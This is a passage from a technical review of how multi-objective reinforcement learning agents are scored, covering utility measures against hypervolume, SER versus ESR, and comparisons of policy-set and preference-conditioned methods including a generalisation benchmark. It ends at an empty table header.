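Under linear utility, the two extreme solutions on the Deep Sea Treasure front score the same as the full set of ten, because none of the eight in between is the best choice at any weight. The table uses uniform weights and takes the full front as the reference set.

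| Treasures found | Hypervolume from (0, −25) | Expected utility | Maximum utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 1155 | 53.65 | 0 |
| Five richest | 1130 | 52.92 | 8 |
| 1 and 124 | 762 | 53.65 | 0 |
| 124 only | 744 | 52.50 | 18 |

Unlike hypervolume, the utility measures rank the two extremes above the five richest treasures. The expected utilities are all close together because the treasure values are much larger than the step counts. Fetching the treasure of 124 every time gives 98% of the maximum. The loss column shows that a user who cares only about time would then spend 19 steps on a trip that could take 1, which the average obscures.

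The units of each objective affect these numbers. The richest treasure is best for 87% of uniformly drawn weights when treasure and steps are in their original units. If the tester divides treasure by 124 and steps by 19, so that both have a similar range, the share falls to 51%. Drawing weights uniformly after changing the units represents a different population of users, so a tester should report both the units and the distribution of weights.

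The tie between two treasures and ten is correct if users' utility really is linear, and storing the other eight policies would then be a waste. It is also correct for users who care only about long-run averages and accept random choices between policies, since mixtures of the extremes beat every solution in between. But the captain with a 14-step deadline on every trip gets 1 from the two extremes and 50 from the full set, and a linear score does not reflect that loss.

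Roijers, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) argued that researchers should derive the set they seek from what they know about the user's utility function, instead of assuming that it must be the Pareto front. By that principle, a linear score is appropriate only when there is reason to think that users' utility functions are linear, for example because all the objectives are amounts of money.

### Non-linear utility

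Zintgraf and colleagues' formulas also work for non-linear utilities. Suppose all users want as much treasure as possible, but each has a strict deadline that is equally likely to be any whole number of steps from 1 to 19. A user's utility is the treasure if the submarine returns by the deadline and zero otherwise. If each user gets the best policy for their deadline, the full set gives an average utility of 535/19, or about 28.2. The two extreme policies alone give 142/19, or about 7.5.

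The numbers 535 and 142 are also the hypervolumes of these two sets from the reference point (0, −20), because hypervolume adds up the richest treasure within reach for every possible deadline. So on this problem hypervolume amounts to an expected utility for users with evenly spread deadlines. Moving the reference point to (0, −50) adds 30 users with deadlines of 20 to 49 steps. They all get 124 from either set, which is why the sets then look so similar. A researcher who uses hypervolume is therefore also making an assumption about users, but less visibly.

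*Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) used maximum utility loss with a broad family of non-linear utilities to test Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), an algorithm that aims to find the whole front, including its concave parts. IPRO starts with a box that must contain every Pareto-optimal return vector. It picks a point in the box and trains a policy to beat that point on every objective. If training succeeds, IPRO adds the policy to its solution set and discards everything the policy dominates. It also discards everything strictly better than the policy on all objectives, which must be unachievable. If training fails, it discards everything strictly better than the chosen point. It repeats this until no undiscovered solution can be more than a chosen distance from the set on any objective.

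That stopping rule limits utility loss, provided training always finds a suitable policy when one exists. If every solution on the true front has a neighbour in the set that is at most 0.1 worse on each objective, a user with linear utility loses at most 0.1, because the weights sum to 1. For users with non-linear utility, the limit also depends on how steep their utility functions are.

Röpke and colleagues generated users by dividing the range of each objective into six parts and giving each cell of the resulting grid random positive slopes. They summed the slopes and rescaled the result into utility functions that never fall as returns improve and run from 0 to 1, so a loss of 0.2 is a fifth of the range. They note that this method favours risk-averse users, so it is not neutral either. Their reference set pooled the final fronts from all runs of all the algorithms.

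On Deep Sea Treasure, IPRO found the complete front in most runs, as did Pareto Conditioned Networks, a method designed for deterministic problems. Envelope and GPI-LS, which rely on linear weights, did significantly worse on hypervolume and maximum utility loss. If the test had used only linear utilities, missing the middle treasures would not have increased their maximum utility loss.

Minecart is a problem with random outcomes, three objectives and a convex front. Two of the three versions of IPRO had lower maximum utility losses on it than every rival, with similar hypervolumes, although the problem should have suited the linear methods. The linear methods did better on a third measure, the distance to the farthest undiscovered solution, at 0.42 against 0.54 and 0.66 for those two versions of IPRO. These results are compatible, since a large gap in returns causes little utility loss if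 no sampled user would prefer the solutions in it.

Röpke and colleagues use a best-in-set comparison and generously let every rival algorithm keep all the good return vectors from its evaluations during training, as IPRO does. This is fair for comparing how well the algorithms search. But Envelope trains a single conditioned network, and the final network may no longer be able to achieve all the return vectors that earlier versions did. Users would get the reported utility only if someone had saved those versions.

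### Averaging before or after applying the utility

When returns are random and utility is non-linear, there are two ways to score a policy. The tester can average the return vectors and apply the utility function to the average, or apply the function to the return from each episode and average the results. Researchers call these scalarised expected returns (SER) and expected scalarised returns (ESR):

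SER = u(E[G]), ESR = E[u(G)],

where G is the return vector from one episode. For linear utility they are equal, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages.

SER and ESR are very different for the captain with a 14-step deadline. Mixing ten trips to the nearest treasure with eight to the richest meets the deadline on average, so its SER is the average treasure, 55.7. That is better than the 50 from always fetching the treasure 14 steps away. But the eight trips to the richest treasure take 19 steps each and miss the deadline, and the other ten bring back only 1 each. The mixture's ESR is therefore 0.56, while always fetching the treasure 14 steps away still scores 50.

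The choice between SER and ESR depends on what users care about. SER suits a commuter who wants a short average journey over months of travel, an example from *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026). A patient who can choose a treatment only once needs ESR.

*Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) shows that the two criteria can rank options differently even without a hard deadline. In its example, one option returns (4,3) or (2,3) with equal probability. The other returns (1,3) with probability 0.9 and (10,2) with probability 0.1. Utility is the sum of the squared returns.

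| Option | Average return | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4,3) or (2,3) | (3, 3) | 18 | 19 |
| (1,3) or (10,2) | (1.9, 2.9) | 12.02 | 19.4 |

The example also shows a problem with Pareto fronts. The steadier option's average return dominates the riskier one's, so an algorithm that compares averages would discard the riskier option, even though a user with this utility function who gets one try would prefer it. Hayes and colleagues propose comparing whole distributions of returns instead. Roughly, one option can replace another only if, for every set of thresholds, its returns are no more likely than the other's to all fall at or below them. Neither option can replace the other here. The steadier one never exceeds (4,3), while the riskier one has a 10% chance of returning 10 on the first objective.

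To measure ESR, a tester must keep the return vector from every episode, because the averages don't contain the necessary information. Training for ESR is also harder. *Multi-objective utility actor critic with utility critic for nonlinear utility function* (2025) states that using single-objective methods to optimise ESR often introduces bias, particularly when utility is non-linear.

### Utility functions with no best policy

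Utility-based scores usually assume that each user has an optimal policy. Rodriguez-Soto points out that an optimal policy may not exist, even with finitely many states and actions, and gives conditions under which one does for both SER and ESR.

In Deep Sea Treasure, for example, suppose a user wants the highest average treasure but gets no utility unless the average trip takes fewer than 10 steps. Choosing between the nearest and the richest treasure with a fair coin gives an average treasure of 62.5, but the average trip takes exactly 10 steps, which is too many. Choosing the nearest treasure 51% of the time lowers the averages to 9.82 steps and a treasure of 61.3. Choosing it 50.1% of the time also stays within the limit and raises the treasure to 62.4. Moving closer to 50% always gives slightly more, and the average can get as close to 62.5 as desired but never reach it. So no policy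 is optimal, and any finite set of policies leaves this user with some loss compared with what is achievable. If the limit allowed exactly 10 steps, the fair coin would be optimal.

Some preferences also can't be written as a utility function. A well-known example is a strict priority order, in which any improvement in safety, however small, outweighs any amount of speed. If a tester is ranking a finite list of return vectors, a large enough weight on safety will reproduce that order. But that weight could be too small once the list includes a new policy that gives up a tiny amount of safety for a great deal of speed. Rodriguez-Soto therefore also looks for conditions under which a utility function at least picks the same best policies as the user's preferences, which is all a user needs to choose a policy.

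## Training methods compared on shared test suites

In principle, a policy set and a preference-conditioned policy can each serve every user with linear utility. Researchers have run both on the same tasks to see which does this better in practice. The results depend heavily on how much training each method gets and how they score it.

### Envelope Q-learning

*A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) introduced Envelope Q-learning. Before then, conditioned methods made little use of experience from one preference weighting when learning about others. Ordinary Q-learning trains a network to predict the total reward that will follow each action in each state. After every step, it moves the prediction towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted prediction for the best next action. In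 the multi-objective version, the network also takes the preference weights as input and predicts a return vector.

The simplest way to train such a network is to choose the next action by its utility under weights w, using only the vectors the network predicts for w. This can waste what the agent already knows. If it found an excellent energy-saving behaviour while practising under some other weights, the update for w has no access to it. Envelope Q-learning searches over weightings as well as actions:

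target = r + γQ(s′, a′, w′), where a′ and w′ are chosen to maximise w · Q(s′, a′, w′).

Suppose the weighting w puts 0.8 on the first objective and 0.2 on the second. Given w, the network's best prediction is (3,5), which has a utility of 3.4. Given a different weighting, the network predicts (8,2) for one of the actions. That vector has a utility of 6.8 under w, so it goes into the target for w.

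The algorithm also replays each stored step under many different weightings, which is valid because the environment's response to an action doesn't depend on the weighting. Yang and colleagues prove that repeating the exact update leads to predictions with optimal utility at every weighting. The proof doesn't cover the neural network they trained, because its updates search only the weightings drawn for the current batch.

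### Coverage ratio and adaptation error

Yang and colleagues proposed two measures for problems whose best solutions are known. Coverage ratio compares the return vectors an agent produces with the known coverage set, counting a vector as a match if it is within a small relative distance of a known solution. Precision is the share of the agent's vectors that match, and recall is the share of known solutions that the agent found. The coverage ratio is their F1 score:

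CR = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

Adaptation error is the average relative shortfall in utility when the agent receives each weighting:

AE = E_w [ |u_w(V(w)) − u*(w)| / u*(w) ],

where u*(w) is the best achievable utility at w. It uses the return vector the agent actually produces for w, so it is a relative of realised expected utility.

The three invented agents show how different the two measures are. The table assumes that (9,1), (6,6) and (1,9) are the known solutions and that weights are uniform.

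| Measure | Fixed | Matching | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage ratio (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Adaptation error (lower is better) | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.55 |

Coverage ratio is the same for the matching agent and the reversed one, because it ignores which weights produced which vector. Adaptation error separates them clearly, but it divides by the best utility, which can be close to zero. In Deep Sea Treasure, the best utility is negative for users who care mostly about time and positive for users who care mostly about treasure, so it passes through zero somewhere in between. Near that point, even a small shortfall becomes a very large relative error. This probably explains why one of the older methods in the experiments had an adaptation error of 139.6 in Deep Sea Treasure.

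The main comparison was with a "scalarised" network that used the simpler update. Each figure averages five runs.

| Task and measure | Scalarised | Envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure, coverage ratio | 0.989 | 0.994 |
| Deep Sea Treasure, adaptation error | 0.165 | 0.152 |
| Fruit tree, coverage ratio | 0.914 | 0.987 |
| Fruit tree, adaptation error | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| Restaurant-booking dialogue, average utility | 2.38 | 2.65 |
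| Super Mario, average utility | 163 | 321 |

The two methods performed nearly equally on Deep Sea Treasure, which had a convex front in this experiment. The fruit tree is a better test of coverage because each of its 64 fruits is the best choice for some weighting. The agent walks down a binary tree, turning left or right six times, and collects a fruit with random amounts of six nutrients. With a seventh level and 128 fruits, both methods did worse, though Envelope stayed ahead.

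In a further test, the agent wasn't told the preference. It saw only a single combined reward and had to find which preference weights earned the most reward when entered into its own network. After 100 episodes of a Mario variant that rewarded only coins, the search gave coins a weight of 0.70. In the variant that rewarded only killing enemies, it gave coins 0.39 and enemies 0.23. The higher weight on coins in that variant could be a fault in the search, or the network's behaviour may not have changed much between those weightings.

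All four methods in the main comparison were conditioned on preferences, so the 2019 results provide little evidence about how a conditioned policy compares with a policy set.

### How the main methods learn

GPI-LS builds a set of policies by training at the corner weights with the largest predicted gain, and combines them by generalised policy improvement. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest weighted value estimate from any stored policy, so it can switch policies during an episode. If the estimates are exact, the combination is at least as good as the best single policy in the set.

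PGMORL, the population method described earlier, uses a fitted model's predictions to choose which pairs of policy and weighting to train next. Zhao and colleagues point out that this selection rule can keep choosing the same policies while others stagnate.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced C-MORL in *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. It first trains a few policies, typically six, at fixed weightings of the objectives. It then picks policies in sparsely covered parts of the Pareto front and trains each to improve one objective at a time, while requiring the return on every other objective to stay above 90% of its value at the previous step. It stores the intermediate policies, up to 200 in the main experiments.

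These methods need a lot of experience, but learning a set of policies may not always require so much. Zhao and colleagues start with policies that each maximise a single objective, then move along the Pareto front by alternating between updates that sacrifice that objective and updates that improve all objectives. They report needing up to 78% fewer interactions with the environment than rival methods.

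Pareto Conditioned Networks (PCN) use a single network that takes a desired return vector as input instead of preference weights. The network learns by imitation from stored episodes, predicting which action the agent took given the state and the return that the episode went on to earn. A user then requests a return similar to one the agent has already achieved. A user who has only preference weights must first convert them into a desired return.

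CAPQL conditions directly on the preference weights. It adds a bonus to the reward that favours varied actions, which keeps the agent from jumping between a few extreme behaviours but also changes what the agent is maximising. In a four-state problem small enough to solve exactly, Kubo and colleagues found that a stronger bonus gave a denser spread of solutions but moved them off the true front.

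PCSAC replaces the weighted sum with a smooth form of Chebyshev scalarisation, so that each weighting has a unique best return vector. CMDPI, from the same paper, also penalises large changes from the previous policy. Both methods optimise a different objective from linear utility, so even a perfectly trained PCSAC agent may lose points if a tester enters a user's linear weights and scores the result by linear utility.

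D3PO, introduced in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, modifies PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. Most PPO-based methods combine the objectives before applying this limit, whereas D3PO applies it to each objective separately and then combines the results. Suppose an action does better than expected by 10 on speed and worse by 8 on energy, and each objective has weight 0.5, so the combined value is +1. While the action's probability is within the limit, both approaches give the same update. Once the probability has risen past the limit, the usual approach stops updating it. D3PO stops only the speed part, so the energy part still pushes the probability back down.

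The paper's main argument for this design is that combining objectives early cancels 50–65% of the learning signal. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same cancellation occurs under D3PO whenever the limit doesn't apply. Some of the cancellation is also appropriate, since an action that helps one objective and harms another may be close to neutral for the user. The more convincing evidence is that switching back to early weighting reduced expected utility on the two-objective humanoid robot from 511 to 287.

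### Shared environments and code

MO-Gymnasium provides more than 20 environments with a common interface, including Deep Sea Treasure, the fruit tree, lunar landing and simulated robots. It also includes Minecart, in which an agent uses a cart to collect two kinds of ore while trying to save fuel. MORL-Baselines implements the algorithms and includes routines for generating evenly spaced weights and calculating scores. With both, researchers don't have to reimplement every rival method.

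Researchers who use the same library can still choose different versions of the robot environments, training budgets, reference points and discounting. Liu and colleagues report an expected utility of about 256 for C-MORL on a two-objective hopping robot. Kubo and colleagues report thousands for other methods on a task of the same name, partly because they sum rewards without discounting. Results are therefore comparable within a paper, but rarely between papers. The tests also use the environment the agent trained in, whereas Teoh and colleagues built a benchmark for testing agents in environments that differ from the one they trained in.

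### Policy sets against conditioned policies

Liu and colleagues ran both kinds of agent on ten tasks, and the table shows three of them. The ant is a four-legged robot rewarded for speed in two directions, and the humanoid is rewarded for running fast and for using its motors sparingly. In the building task, the agent controls heating in 23 zones, with separate rewards on each of three floors for comfort, energy cost and steady power use. Q-Pensieve is a conditioned method that reuses earlier snapshots of its value network.

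| Task | Method | Kind | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 2 objectives | CAPQL | conditioned | 1.11 × 10⁵ | 216 | 180 |
| | Q-Pensieve | conditioned | 2.55 × 10⁵ | 314 | 3,630 |
| | PGMORL | set | 0.35 × 10⁵ | 81 | 2,200 |
| | GPI-LS | set | 3.10 × 10⁵ | 428 | 3,610 |
| | C-MORL | set | 3.13 × 10⁵ | 429 | 1,670 |
| Humanoid, 2 objectives | CAPQL | conditioned | 3.30 × 10⁵ | 475 | 0 |
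| | Q-Pensieve | conditioned | 0.90 × 10⁵ | 189 | 10,800 |
| | PGMORL | set | 2.62 × 10⁵ | 406 | 1,300 |
| | GPI-LS | set | 1.98 × 10⁵ | 367 | 0 |
| | C-MORL | set | 3.43 × 10⁵ | 478 | 1,800 |
| Building, 9 objectives | CAPQL | conditioned | 4.29 × 10³¹ | 3,310 | 4,340 |
| | Q-Pensieve | conditioned | 7.28 × 10³¹ | 3,460 | 1,040 |
| | C-MORL | set | 7.93 × 10³¹ | 3,500 | 2,790 |

C-MORL had the highest hypervolume on all ten tasks and the highest expected utility on nine, but its lead over the best rival was often tiny. On the humanoid task, CAPQL was 3 points behind in expected utility, with a standard deviation of 4. CAPQL's sparsity of 0 on that task suggests that it offered only one behaviour. On the ant task, the gap between C-MORL and GPI-LS was 1 point, with a standard deviation of 19 for each. PGMORL and GPI-LS have no results on the building task because they hadn't finished after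 100 hours.

In the table, neither policy sets nor conditioned methods were consistently better. On the ant, policy sets ranked both first and last. On the humanoid, one conditioned method nearly tied for first and another came last.

*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* reran C-MORL and compared it with D3PO, giving each method 5 million interactions on these tasks. The next table shows those results beside the ones Liu and colleagues first published.

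| Task | Measure | C-MORL, first published | C-MORL, rerun | D3PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Hypervolume | 3.13 × 10⁵ | 0.59 × 10⁵ | 2.88 × 10⁵ |
| | Expected utility | 429 | 134 | 398 |
| | Sparsity | 1,670 | 130 | 750 |
| Humanoid | Hypervolume | 3.43 × 10⁵ | 2.08 × 10⁵ | 4.03 × 10⁵ |
| | Expected utility | 478 | 354 | 556 |
| | Sparsity | 1,800 | 6,500 | 30 |
| Building | Hypervolume | 7.93 × 10³¹ | 6.38 × 10³¹ | 7.77 × 10³¹ |
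| | Expected utility | 3,500 | 3,440 | 3,500 |
| | Sparsity | 2,790 | 1,010 | 3 |

D3PO, which trains a single network, achieved higher expected utility than a rerun of C-MORL, which trains a set of policies, on all six of the paper's continuous-action tasks. Against C-MORL's published results, D3PO would have won on one task, tied on one and lost on four. Whether a single network can match a set of policies therefore depends on which C-MORL results one trusts.

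The paper's other comparisons are harder to use. Twelve of its fifteen figures for PreCo, a conditioned method, on the robot tasks are identical to the figures Liu and colleagues published for GPI-LS, including the standard deviations. The other three have the same standard deviations but different means. Half of the CAPQL figures also match the earlier paper exactly. Independent training runs would almost never match like this, so the numbers were probably copied, and in PreCo's case put under the wrong name. If so, the runs that produced them didn't get 5 million steps. The expected utility of 367 given earlier for PreCo on the humanoid is one of the twelve, so it probably belongs to GPI-LS and isn't evidence about PreCo.

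### How much training each method gets

The D3PO paper attributes the gap between the two sets of C-MORL results to an error in the original step count. C-MORL and PGMORL collect experience in six to eight parallel copies of the environment, but according to the paper, their published budgets count the steps in only one. If so, a stated budget of 1.5 million steps was actually 9 to 12 million, and C-MORL had far more experience than the methods Liu and colleagues compared it with.

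Kubo and colleagues also changed C-MORL's step counting to include parallel workers, which gives the complaint some support. But the change in counting may not explain the whole difference in results. If the complaint is right, the rerun trained on roughly half as much experience as the original run, but expected utility on the ant fell by more than two thirds. When Liu and colleagues doubled C-MORL's training on the hopping robot, expected utility rose only from 255 to 263. The rerun also used newer versions of the robots, and settings tuned for the old versions may have worked poorly on the new ones.

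Comparing methods at equal numbers of environment steps makes sense when data is hard to collect, as with a physical robot. A developer with a fast simulator may care more about hours of computing. The methods also differ in how much storage they need when deployed, since a policy set may have to store 200 networks while a conditioned agent needs only one.

Storing fewer policies barely hurts performance on some tasks but hurts it substantially on others. With at most 20 policies instead of 200, C-MORL's expected utility on the ant fell only from 429 to 427. On the fruit tree it fell from 6.53 to 6.14, about the same as Envelope's 6.15, and its hypervolume dropped by more than a third. Even the smallest fruit tree that Yang and colleagues tested had 32 best fruits, so 20 policies can't cover it.

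### Which weights the tester tries

Like Zhao and colleagues, Liu and colleagues score agents on an evenly spaced grid of weightings that gets coarser as the number of objectives grows.

| Objectives | Spacing | Weightings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 101 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 66 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 286 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 21 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 45 |

A spacing of 0.5 leaves out every user who cares about more than two objectives and inflates the scores of specialists. The invented matching agent has an expected utility of 7 under uniform weights. A grid with a spacing of 0.01 gives 7.02, but a spacing of 0.5 gives 7.67, because two of the grid's three points are at the extremes. The fixed agent gets 6 in all three cases.

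The coarse grid may have helped C-MORL on the fruit tree in another way. C-MORL started there with 21 policies trained at evenly spread weightings, and the six-objective test grid also has 21 weightings. If these are the same weightings, which seems likely, C-MORL was tested mainly on preferences for which it had trained individual policies. A conditioned policy trained on preferences from the whole space would not have had this advantage.

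In that test, C-MORL scored 6.53 and Envelope 6.15. When Kubo and colleagues tested C-MORL on the fruit tree with their own grid and a budget of 2 million steps, it scored 4.41, against 4.99 for PCSAC and 4.85 for CMDPI. The two tests also differed in their budgets and in the other methods they included, so the grid isn't the only possible reason that C-MORL led in one test and trailed in the other.

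### Removing dominated solutions

Liu and colleagues run a conditioned policy at every weighting on the grid, then discard the dominated return vectors before calculating hypervolume and sparsity. Discarding them doesn't change hypervolume, since a dominated vector adds no volume, but the scores can't reflect how many weightings produced dominated returns.

Suppose a hypothetical agent returns (9,1) when the first weight is exactly 1, (1,9) when it is exactly 0, and (0,0) at the other 99 weightings on the grid. After the tester discards the dominated vectors, the agent has a hypervolume of 17 and a best-in-set expected utility of 7.02, both the same as the matching agent's. But its realised expected utility is 18/101, or about 0.18.

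Real agents show a milder form of this. When Liu and colleagues ran Q-Pensieve on a three-objective ant at weightings spaced 0.1 apart, most of the weightings produced dominated returns. They see this as an advantage of policy sets, since dominated policies can be deleted from a set. That advantage holds if the stored return estimates are accurate, but a conditioned policy can get much the same benefit from the lookup table described earlier.

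Their expected-utility comparison counts the bad requests, but it favours policy sets because it scores a conditioned policy on the utility it realises for each request and a policy set on the best utility available in the set. Reporting the share of requests that produced dominated returns alongside the hypervolume would show how much of the problem is poor matching and how much is poor training.

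### What average ranks hide

Kubo and colleagues ran the most carefully matched of these comparisons. They trained six methods on eight MO-Gymnasium tasks with discrete actions, using eight random seeds and 2 million steps for each. They then scored all the return vectors with one script, using the same reference points and preferences. Five methods shared a codebase, and C-MORL used its official one. The script appears to use best-in-set utility for every method, since the weights used to calculate utility are separate from those given to the policies.

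The methods were ranked on each of the eight tasks, and the ranks were averaged. CMDPI had the best average rank on hypervolume by a wide margin, at 1.75 against 3.00 for PCSAC and 4.12 for C-MORL. It also came first on expected utility, but there the average ranks ranged only from 3.12 to 3.88, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The table shows expected utility on four of the tasks and the average rank over all eight.

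| Task | CAPQL | PreCo | C-MORL | PCSAC | CMDPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure, convex | 2.6 | 2.6 | 6.7 | −41.8 | 3.2 |
| Deep Sea Treasure, concave | 20.5 | 0.8 | 33.6 | −30.3 | 41.5 |
| Lunar landing | 12.4 | 11.5 | −4.4 | −1.1 | −8.6 |
| Minecart | −6.4 | −0.7 | −1.0 | −6.2 | −4.1 |
| Average rank, eight tasks | 3.50 | 3.38 | 3.62 | 3.50 | 3.12 |

PCSAC and CAPQL have the same average rank, although PCSAC failed badly on both versions of Deep Sea Treasure. CMDPI has the best overall rank but came last of the six methods on lunar landing. Someone choosing a method for a particular problem would learn more from the individual scores than from the average ranks.

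Ranks also don't show whether any method did well. On the concave map, CMDPI came first with 41.5, but an agent that always fetched the treasure of 124 would score 52.5, as calculated earlier. On the convex map, CAPQL and PreCo scored 2.60 in every run, with a sparsity of 0. An agent that always fetches a treasure of 8.2 from three steps away gets the same result. Linear weights can reach every point on the convex map's front, so its shape can't explain why CAPQL and PreCo found so little of it.

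On Minecart, hypervolume and expected utility ranked the methods differently. C-MORL had the second-best expected utility but a hypervolume of zero, which a cart would produce if it saved fuel by hardly ever delivering ore. PCSAC had the second-highest hypervolume but one of the lowest expected utilities, as one would expect from a cart that delivers ore but burns too much fuel.

The published ranks for sparsity appear to be reversed. The paper states that lower sparsity is better and gives C-MORL the best average rank, 2.38, yet C-MORL had the highest sparsity of the six methods on five of the eight tasks. Recalculating the ranks from the individual scores reproduces the published figures if the highest sparsity is ranked first. If the lowest is ranked first, C-MORL comes last, with an average rank of 4.62. Neither order is a good guide to which method serves users best, because a collapsed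 front scores 0, the best possible sparsity.

On eight robot tasks with continuous actions, PCSAC and a more recent method, COLA, tied for the best hypervolume rank (2.00) among methods that don't learn a model of the environment. COLA had the higher expected utility on the half-cheetah, a running robot (7,020 to PCSAC's 2,570), while PCSAC had the higher expected utility on the humanoid (5,850 to COLA's 1,700).

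The same experiment included methods that learn a model of the environment and practise inside it, which got only 500,000 real steps. Among these, the two conditioned methods, CAPQL and PCSAC, beat GPI-PD, a model-based relative of GPI-LS, in both hypervolume and expected utility on all eight tasks. However, GPI-PD was built on a different underlying learner, which can matter more than how a method handles preferences. On the three-objective ant, switching from CAPQL to PCSAC changed expected utility by less than 100, while adding the learned model raised it from 2,040 to 4,530 for CAPQL and from 2,130 to 4,540 for PCSAC, with a quarter of the real experience. GPI-PD scored 930 on that task, and the experiment can't show how much of the deficit comes from using a policy set.

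## The MORL-Generalization benchmark: the same preferences in changed environments

An agent that performs well for every preference in one environment may do so for only a few in another. For example, a one-legged robot may trade speed against energy use well on a rough floor but fall over on a slippery one, whatever weights the user enters. Teoh and colleagues built the MORL-Generalization benchmark to measure how much of its range of trade-offs an agent keeps when the environment changes.

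### One Pareto front per environment

The benchmark adds a context to the multi-objective decision process. The context is a list of settings, such as gravity, floor friction or the layout of a maze, that stay the same throughout an episode. Each context has its own transition probabilities, rewards and starting states. A policy's return vector depends on all of these, so each context has its own Pareto front. For example, a policy that makes a robot lean forward as it hops is fast on a normal floor, but it may not be on the Pareto front for a slippery floor because the robot falls.

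Teoh and colleagues define success over a family of environments in two ways. If users choose from a front, the agent should learn every policy that is undominated in at least one context. If users state their weights, the agent should learn, for each weighting w, the policy with the highest average utility over contexts:

max over policies π of E_c [ u_w(V_c(π)) ],

where V_c(π) is the return vector of π in context c.

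These definitions can favour different policies. Suppose that, for one user, a fast gait has a utility of 10 on a normal floor and 0 on a slippery one, a crouching gait has 2 and 8, and a cautious gait has 6 and 6. The cautious gait has the highest average, but it is best on neither floor, so the first definition may leave it out. A policy that could detect the floor and switch gaits would average 9, so the cautious gait is the best choice only for an agent that can't tell the floors apart. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) makes the same point about single-objective agents, whose policies have to compromise if they see only the current state and different contexts require incompatible behaviours.

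An agent can't infer a robot's mass or the friction of the floor from the robot's positions and velocities at one moment, so the benchmark also shows the agent its last two states and actions. Teoh and colleagues want the observations to contain everything an optimal policy needs, since otherwise no agent could get the maximum score. Two steps may not always be enough, because they provide no information about the floor while the robot is in mid-air.

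The same weights can express different trade-offs in different environments. In *Building2Building*, Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026) created 6,000 simulated buildings for testing heating and cooling controllers. They argue that one set of weights can hardly express the same balance of comfort and energy in all of them, because the scale of energy use depends on the building and its equipment. They therefore divide each part of the reward by a constant that depends on the type of building and a baseline controller's performance. Their agents maximise a single combined reward, but the user of a multi-objective agent would face the same problem after moving to a larger building.

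### Deriving the generalisation ratios

Raw hypervolumes are hard to average across environments because some environments offer much larger returns than others. Teoh and colleagues' main measure, the normalised hypervolume generalisation ratio (NHGR), corrects for this in four steps.

1. For each test environment, the tester finds a reference front. If the true front is unknown, the tester trains specialist agents in that environment alone, pools their return vectors and discards the dominated ones.
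2. The tester notes the lowest and highest value of each objective on the reference front, v_min and v_max, and rescales every return vector V to (V − v_min)/(v_max − v_min). The reference front now runs from 0 to 1 on each objective.
3. The tester calculates the hypervolume of the generalist, the agent trained across environments, with the origin as the reference point. The result is the normalised hypervolume, HV_norm.
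4. The tester divides it by the normalised hypervolume of the reference front:

NHGR = HV_norm(generalist) / HV_norm(reference front).

The last step corrects for the shape of the front, because a front that bulges outwards encloses more volume than one with a dent. The table shows average scores for GPI-LS on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot.

| Measure | Default | Slippery | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
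| Hypervolume | 140,000 | 93,000 | 57,000 |
| Normalised hypervolume | 0.20 | 0.094 | 0.065 |
| NHGR | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

Dividing the second row by the third gives the normalised hypervolumes of the reference fronts, about 0.77, 0.67 and 0.65. The fronts have fairly similar shapes, so the last step changes the comparison little. GPI-LS does fall further short of the reference in the changed environments.

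The rescaling in step 2 cancels out of the final ratio because it divides both hypervolumes by the same number. NHGR is therefore the ordinary hypervolume ratio with the reference point at v_min, the worst value of each objective on the reference front. This avoids an arbitrary choice of reference point, but it can badly underrate a good agent. In Deep Sea Treasure, v_min is (1, −19), the reference point from which the two extreme treasures score zero. An agent that found only those two would get an NHGR of 0, even though it would serve every user with linear utility perfectly.

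The second measure, the expected utility generalisation ratio (EUGR), divides the generalist's expected utility by that of the reference front:

EUGR = EU(generalist) / EU(reference front).

It uses best-in-set utility and doesn't rescale the returns, on the grounds that the utility function should already reflect how much each objective matters. The next table scores the three invented agents, assuming that the specialists found (9,1), (6,6) and (1,9). The last row replaces the generalist's best-in-set utility with realised utility, which the benchmark doesn't use.

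| Measure | Fixed | Matching | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHGR | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| EUGR | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| EUGR with realised utility | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.42 |

The fixed agent gets a perfect NHGR because (6,6) is the only point on the front that beats (1,1) on both objectives. The score does not show that the agent ignores preferences. EUGR ranks the matching agent above the fixed one. Like ordinary expected utility, it separates the matching agent from the reversed agent only in its realised version.

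EUGR also depends on where each reward scale has its zero. Adding 100 to every return would raise the fixed agent's score from 0.84 to 0.99 without changing its behaviour. If an agent's utility and the reference utility were both negative, an agent that did worse than the reference would get a ratio above 1. Several agents in the benchmark had negative average utility but a published EUGR of exactly 0.00 in every run, so the software probably replaces negative ratios with zero.

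### Eight algorithms in six domains

Teoh and colleagues tested eight multi-objective algorithms in six domains, with five random seeds each. Not every algorithm suited every domain, so 33 of the 48 combinations have results. After each training episode, the software drew new environment settings at random, a method called domain randomisation. The test environments were fixed, and where possible the researchers built them from the extremes of the training ranges. In the hardest version of Hopper, the one-legged robot has a nearly weightless torso and foot and a heavy thigh and leg, and the floor has a tenth of the usual friction.

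The table shows the algorithm with the best NHGR in each domain. The NHGR figures are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results. The EUGR figures are ordinary means for the same algorithm. MORL/D trains a population of policies that share stored experience, and one version also adapts their weights during training.

| Domain | What changes | Best algorithm | NHGR | EUGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
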